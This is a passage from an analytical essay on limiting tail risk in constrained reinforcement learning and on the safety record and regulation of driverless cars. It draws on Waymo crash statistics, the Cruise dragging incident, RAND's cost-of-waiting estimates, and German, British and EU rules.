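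Yang and colleagues' row is the fairest comparison, because the two policies come from the same method and differ only in α. The return fell by 40%, the mean cost fell from 23.4 to 20.8, and the mean cost of the worst half of episodes fell from 28.7 to 22.6. In exchange for the lower return, harm fell on average as well as in the tail.

Their Gaussian version gives a purer measure of the price of a narrower spread, though both of its policies were over budget:

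| Limit on | Return | Mean cost | Worst half of episodes | Best half of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 19.6 |
| CVaR 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.2 |

The tail limit hardly changed the mean, but it made bad episodes much milder and good episodes much worse, and it reduced return by 16%. A designer who chooses the second policy mostly gets more consistent episodes in exchange for the lost return. However, the figures pool 100 episodes from each of ten training runs, so some of the wide spread under the first limit may come from differences between the ten trained policies rather than from chance within any one of them.

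The same experiment includes an example of the hardest case for risk aversion. Another standard method had a return of 21.5, a mean cost of 43.0 and a worst-half mean of 50.4. The Gaussian version with a limit on the mean did better on return and mean cost but worse in the tail. Preferring the other method would mean accepting more harm on average and less return to get a milder worst half.

McCarthy and colleagues used a maze with a simpler version of the same choice. A short path usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 when a guard appears, which happens in 10% of episodes. A longer path always has a cost of 4 and earns less reward. The short path's mean cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, so it does slightly less harm on average than the long path. With a cost limit of 5 on the worst 5% of episodes, the learner has to learn to take the long path. If the guard appears 15% of the time,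 the short path's mean cost rises to 4.7, which gives even someone who looks only at expected harm a reason to consider the long path.

A learner that limited only the mean took the short path in all ten training runs at each guard rate, 15% and 10%. Yang and colleagues' algorithm found the long path in six of ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time and in three when it appeared 10% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues observed that this algorithm could get stuck and take neither path. Their own method found the long path in all ten runs at the 15% rate and in eight at the 10% rate. Much of the return that seems lost to a tail limit may therefore reflect poor exploration during training, which better algorithms can reduce, rather than a trade-off in the task itself.

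They also trained controllers to heat and cool a building through rare power cuts. The reward is a penalty for drawing electricity from the grid, and the cost measures how far the temperature strays from a comfortable range. Limiting the cost of the worst 5% of episodes more than doubled the penalty, from 606 to 1,299. The mean cost fell by 19% and the cost of the worst episodes by 18%, so the whole distribution moved down. A tighter limit on the mean might have reduced both by as much.

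### Why tail estimates are noisy

All these methods have to estimate the tail from few episodes. Suppose a tester runs the high-variance policy 100 times and averages the ten worst costs. If at least ten episodes are severe, the estimate is 100, which is correct. If only seven are severe, it is 70. Because the estimate can fall below 100 but never exceed it, it averages about 88, and it is too low in 45% of such tests.

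A learner often has even less data to set its penalty. One method that Tetteh and Fleming tried uses the last ten episodes, so the worst 10% is a single episode. For the high-variance policy, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is severe, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0 rather than 100. The learner would keep raising and lowering the weight on cost even though the policy's risk had not changed. It can't easily use older episodes because, as Chemingui and colleagues point out, every update changes the policy and therefore the distribution of costs.

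Smaller tails make CVaR harder to estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that, for a fixed number of episodes, the variance of a CVaR estimate divided by the square of the true CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the tail fraction. A learner that switches from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore needs about ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a quantile critic's typical error across all percentiles is δ, its error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, which is about 3.2δ for the worst 10% and 10δ for the worst 1%.

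The Cantelli method is less affected, because it estimates the mean and variance from every episode with a cost above zero. In Tangri and Calliess's tests, its relative noise stayed flat as the limit tightened, while a CVaR method's grew. But this advantage holds only if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than ε, the share allowed to exceed the budget. If a delivery robot does no harm in 9,999 deliveries and severe harm in one, its mean and variance depend on that one delivery as much as its CVaR does.

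The noise also affects what researchers can report. Keswani and colleagues tested each trained policy on 30 episodes, so the worst 10% would have been three episodes. They report only mean costs, and their method had the lowest or tied for the lowest in seven of ten tasks. Their method uses the tail to set its penalty, but these results don't show whether the tail shrank.

### What a violation count measures

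Even an exact estimate of these tails would be a poor measure of injuries. McCarthy and colleagues explain that in the navigation tasks, hitting an obstacle, entering a danger zone and pressing the wrong button each add 1 to the cost. A robot that spends 100 steps at the edge of a danger zone has a cost of 100, while one that hits an obstacle once and moves away has a cost of 1. The highest-cost episodes in these experiments may therefore involve long violations rather than dangerous ones.

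The simulators count every violation equally, and weighting them differently could reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy spends 100 steps in a danger zone in each of the worst 10% of its episodes but never hits anything, while another spends 13 steps there and hits a pedestrian once. Their CVaR 0.1 values are 100 and 14, so a tail limit of 25 accepts only the second policy, which hits pedestrians. If a collision counts as much as 200 steps in the danger zone, the values become 100 and 213. A designer has to set these weights before choosing between the mean and the tail.

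In other tasks, what counts as harm is further from actual harm: speeding in the running tasks, discomfort in the heated building, and the robot's energy use in Tangri and Calliess's battery task. Limiting energy use necessarily limits how fast the robot can run, so the gap between their method's return of 81 and the 1,321 of a learner with no limit mostly reflects the energy needed for running.

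Keswani and colleagues' driving simulator is closer to a real safety problem. The car incurs a cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle or an obstacle or for leaving the road, and the budget is 0.1 per episode instead of 25. None of the methods they tested met that budget, even on average.

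## Rare severe failures in automated driving

Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, so people can test these positions against real injuries. A fleet may injure fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance and still, on rare occasions, fail in ways a careful human would have avoided. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the standard is the average driver, a careful driver, or some absolute level of safety.

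### A positive balance of risk

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, drew up 20 rules. Under the second, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise to do less harm than human drivers, a condition the commission calls a "positive balance of risks". Under the third, technically unavoidable residual risks don't count against introducing such systems if that balance is fundamentally positive.

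The commission requires a better average but does not treat it as sufficient, so it is not judging by expected harm alone. The same rule puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations". A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission wrote only that automated driving "may be" ethically mandated, and denied that a general gain in safety could by itself justify making the technology compulsory.

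The commission also classes any death or serious injury caused by an automated vehicle as a wrong, however many other people the fleet saves. But the manufacturer is not necessarily liable. The maker of an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent this, and the commission would treat automated cars the same way.

The commission's condition for programming a car to minimise the number of victims is stricter. The programming must reduce the risk to "every single road user in equal measure". Programming that does this was in the interest even of the people it later harms, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, and the reasoning is close to Frick's defence of the risky vaccine. A fleet could be much safer on average than human drivers and still fail this condition.

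### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, quantified the case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the sale of automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model with 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

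*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, in Canadian Underwriter, quotes passages reporting that early deployment of autonomous vehicles saved more lives over 15 years than waiting did in nearly all the conditions explored. Over the long term, according to the same passages, waiting led to a comparable number of deaths at best, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

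A much simpler calculation shows where savings of that size have to come from. If D is the number of road deaths per year with human drivers only, s the share of miles that automated cars drive, and e the fraction by which they cut the death rate, then

$$\text{lives saved per year} = D \times s \times e$$

Suppose D, the number of road deaths a year, is 35,000, close to the US figure that RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 20% of the miles would then save 700 lives a year, or 7,000 in a decade. Cars that are 90% safer and drive half the miles would save 15,750 a year. If early deployment brings about that second stage ten years sooner, it saves about 157,500 lives. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the assumption that deploying cars sooner makes them improve and spread sooner. Someone who thinks they could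 improve as quickly in simulation, or with a human supervisor on board, would expect waiting to cause far fewer deaths.

A severe crash can also end a programme. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes. In the first, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In the second, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian. Cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers would still have 90 fatal crashes for every 100 that human drivers have. If one of those crashes led to a ten-year ban, early deployment could save fewer lives than waiting. Even a risk-neutral planner should count this possibility, as with the accident that ends a delivery service.

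### Crash records of driverless cars

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the cars have driven. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), another preprint, can include other companies because it compares the mix of crash types among crashes that have occurred, which does not require mileage. However, this comparison does not show how often a fleet crashes.

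Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records for all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known:

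| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Serious crashes have fallen by more than injury crashes in general, so these cars do not look like the high-variance policy. Someone who gives extra weight to severe harm has even more reason to prefer them to the average driver than someone who counts all injury crashes equally.

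The figures come from Waymo itself, but its data are public and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction relative to human drivers was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues independently checked the claim for about 50 million miles driven up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower (68–89%).

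The two comparisons differ considerably for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, whereas Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap comes from the human crash rates they use. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for the streets its cars use and for injuries that nobody reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues give a rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area, without those adjustments. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still nearly 50% lower than that, although this comparison mixes two definitions of an injury crash.

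Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because carrying no passengers doesn't prevent collisions.

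The average driver is also a low standard. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human rate includes people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a human could. Waymo offers two partial answers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, still under peer review according to Waymo's website, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. The second comparison accounts for better vehicles but not for more careful drivers. In simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused those crashes, so simulating them can't reveal kinds of failure that only the software would produce.

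### Too few miles to settle the death rate

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about once per 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. At the human rate, it would have had 1.1 on average, with about a 33% chance of having none. By the 3/n bound, its true rate could have been as high as 2.7 times the human rate.

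At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to about six involvements in fatal crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, but the company does not report deaths separately. If only one of the three was fatal, that would be weak but statistically significant evidence of a lower death rate, since a fleet with the human rate would have one fatal crash or none only about 2% of the time. If two were fatal, the chance of a fleet with the human rate having two or fewer would be 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to establish a difference in deaths.

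How precisely crash rates can be compared depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are plenty for comparing injury crash rates. Its three serious crashes are enough to show a large reduction in serious crashes, but not to establish its death rate. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, that Waymo has covered only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, but that fraction has little bearing on the comparison.

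The problem is far worse for a car that only just passes RAND's lowest threshold. A company would have to drive about 16 billion miles, nearly 60 times Waymo's total, to have even a 50% chance of showing that the car's death rate is 10% below human drivers'. A regulator could not confirm such a small improvement before allowing the cars on the road in large numbers. It would have to rely on data from less severe crashes, simulation, or an engineering argument about why deaths should be rare.

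Past miles are also imperfect evidence about future ones, because Waymo combines the results of all its software versions. Miles driven before an update can't reveal a fault that the update introduces. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such a fault can be dangerous without yet having injured anyone, so it may not appear in the injury figures.

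### Risk moved onto particular people

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average can hide a shift of risk onto particular road users. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If automated cars replaced those drivers and killed 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians would face 50% more risk.

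People who judge by expected harm would accept this change, since rejecting it would mean 30 more deaths, though they would keep looking for a way to protect pedestrians too. The German commission's condition of an equal reduction for everyone would rule it out. A contractualist's judgment would depend on who the pedestrians are. If everyone in the city drives on some days and walks on others, each person's total risk may still fall, but someone who never uses a car is worse off.

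The best factual reply to Koopman is to count the crashes separately for each group. In this table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo's rate equals the human rate, and the brackets hold 95% intervals:

| Person outside a car | Teoh and colleagues, crashes to 2024 | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |
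| Motorcyclist | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 0.19 (0.08–0.37) |

The earlier data included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to resolve Koopman's concern. They were compatible with a large reduction in risk and also with more than three times the human rate. Waymo later reported nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate, so it is unlikely that Waymo has shifted risk from people in cars to people outside them. The reductions are not equal, however. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, so even a fleet that made every group safer would not meet the strictest reading of the German condition.

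Average results for a broad group can also hide an increase in risk to a smaller group within it. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where the human crash rate would have led to 93. Suppose wheelchair users would have been the victims in 2% of those 93, or about two. If all seven of Waymo's victims used wheelchairs, the risk to wheelchair users would have nearly quadrupled while the risk to pedestrians as a whole fell by 93%. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the published categories could not reveal it.

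Designers can also program a car to account for how risk is distributed among people. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Maximilian Geisslinger and co-authors, describes a planner that estimates the risk each possible path would create for each person nearby. It chooses a path by weighing the total risk, the inequality between people's risks and the position of the worst-off person, with further rules for responsibility and maximum acceptable risk.

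Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. Passing close creates 6 units of risk for the cyclist and 1 for the car's passenger. Passing wide brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic and creates 4 units each for the cyclist and the passenger. The close pass has the lower total risk, 7 against 8, but the wide pass spreads risk more equally and leaves the worst-off person with less. A planner that minimizes the total plus w times the highest individual risk passes wide whenever w is above one half, accepting slightly more expected harm so that the cyclist does not bear most of it.

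This differs from aversion to variance in the number of deaths. In Thoma's lane-changing case, changing lanes reduces the total risk, makes it more equal and lowers the highest risk to any one person, so all three measures favour it. Someone who stays in lane to avoid a double death must therefore justify that choice on other grounds.

Geisslinger and his co-authors ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Such tests can measure how a change in the weights moves risk from one road user to another, but not which weights are right. The results also depend on the planner's estimates of probability and harm. If it underestimates the danger to wheelchair users, a large weight on the worst-off person will not protect them, because the planner will not identify them as the worst off.

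### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

An attentive human might also have hit her, since another car had thrown her into the Cruise car's path without warning. But a careful driver who had just hit someone would most likely have stayed stopped until they knew where that person was. The dragging is therefore a clear example of a rare, severe failure that most people would have avoided. Every copy of the software shared the fault, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to fix it.

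California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the company had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

The federal penalties were only for how Cruise reported the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. Later that year the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

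The suspension is therefore weak evidence that regulators refuse to accept a risk of rare severe injury, however low the average harm. They might have acted less harshly if Cruise had described the whole crash at once. Even a regulator that judges cars only by expected harm has a good reason to punish concealment severely if it relies on a company's reports to estimate rare risks, because it can't know the expected harm without complete reports.

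A more recent crash, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries, is a rough comparison. The National Transportation Safety Board began investigating it in 2026, and Waymo kept its service running. The two cases differ in how severe the injury was and how the company behaved, so we can't tell from them which mattered more to regulators.

The school-zone crash also shows why the choice of human comparison matters. One could compare the car's braking with that of an attentive driver travelling at the same speed when the child appeared. One could also compare its speed with that of a careful driver, who might have slowed down beforehand because children were likely to be near a school. A car could react faster than any human and still do worse than the careful driver because it had not slowed down in advance.

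### What British and EU rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without those cars. A fleet that is safer than the average driver could still fall short of the first aim, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

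The second aim depends on how much people travel as well as how safely each car drives. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but that threshold is wrong. If a robotaxi has 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, 100 robotaxi miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 miles driven by humans. The service therefore reduces injury crashes only if those 100 miles, including the empty ones between passengers, replace more than 18 miles of human driving. Trips that replace car journeys easily meet that condition, but trips that replace walks or train rides may not.

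The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires the absence of unreasonable risk, judged partly by comparison with manual driving in similar conditions. Its indicative limit for overall risk is one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, between a sixth and a fifth of the human rate of fatal involvements in Teoh and colleagues' American data.

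A limit on deaths per hour only limits an average, so it doesn't account for common-cause failures or for who dies. A company also couldn't demonstrate compliance before launch through road tests alone. By the 3/n bound, it would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed, nearly three times as far as Waymo has driven. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to show how they have identified and managed hazards, and authorities to check this through audits and tests. These checks can find a fault like the one in Cruise's software before it hurts anyone, but only if someone thinks to test how the car behaves when a person is underneath it.
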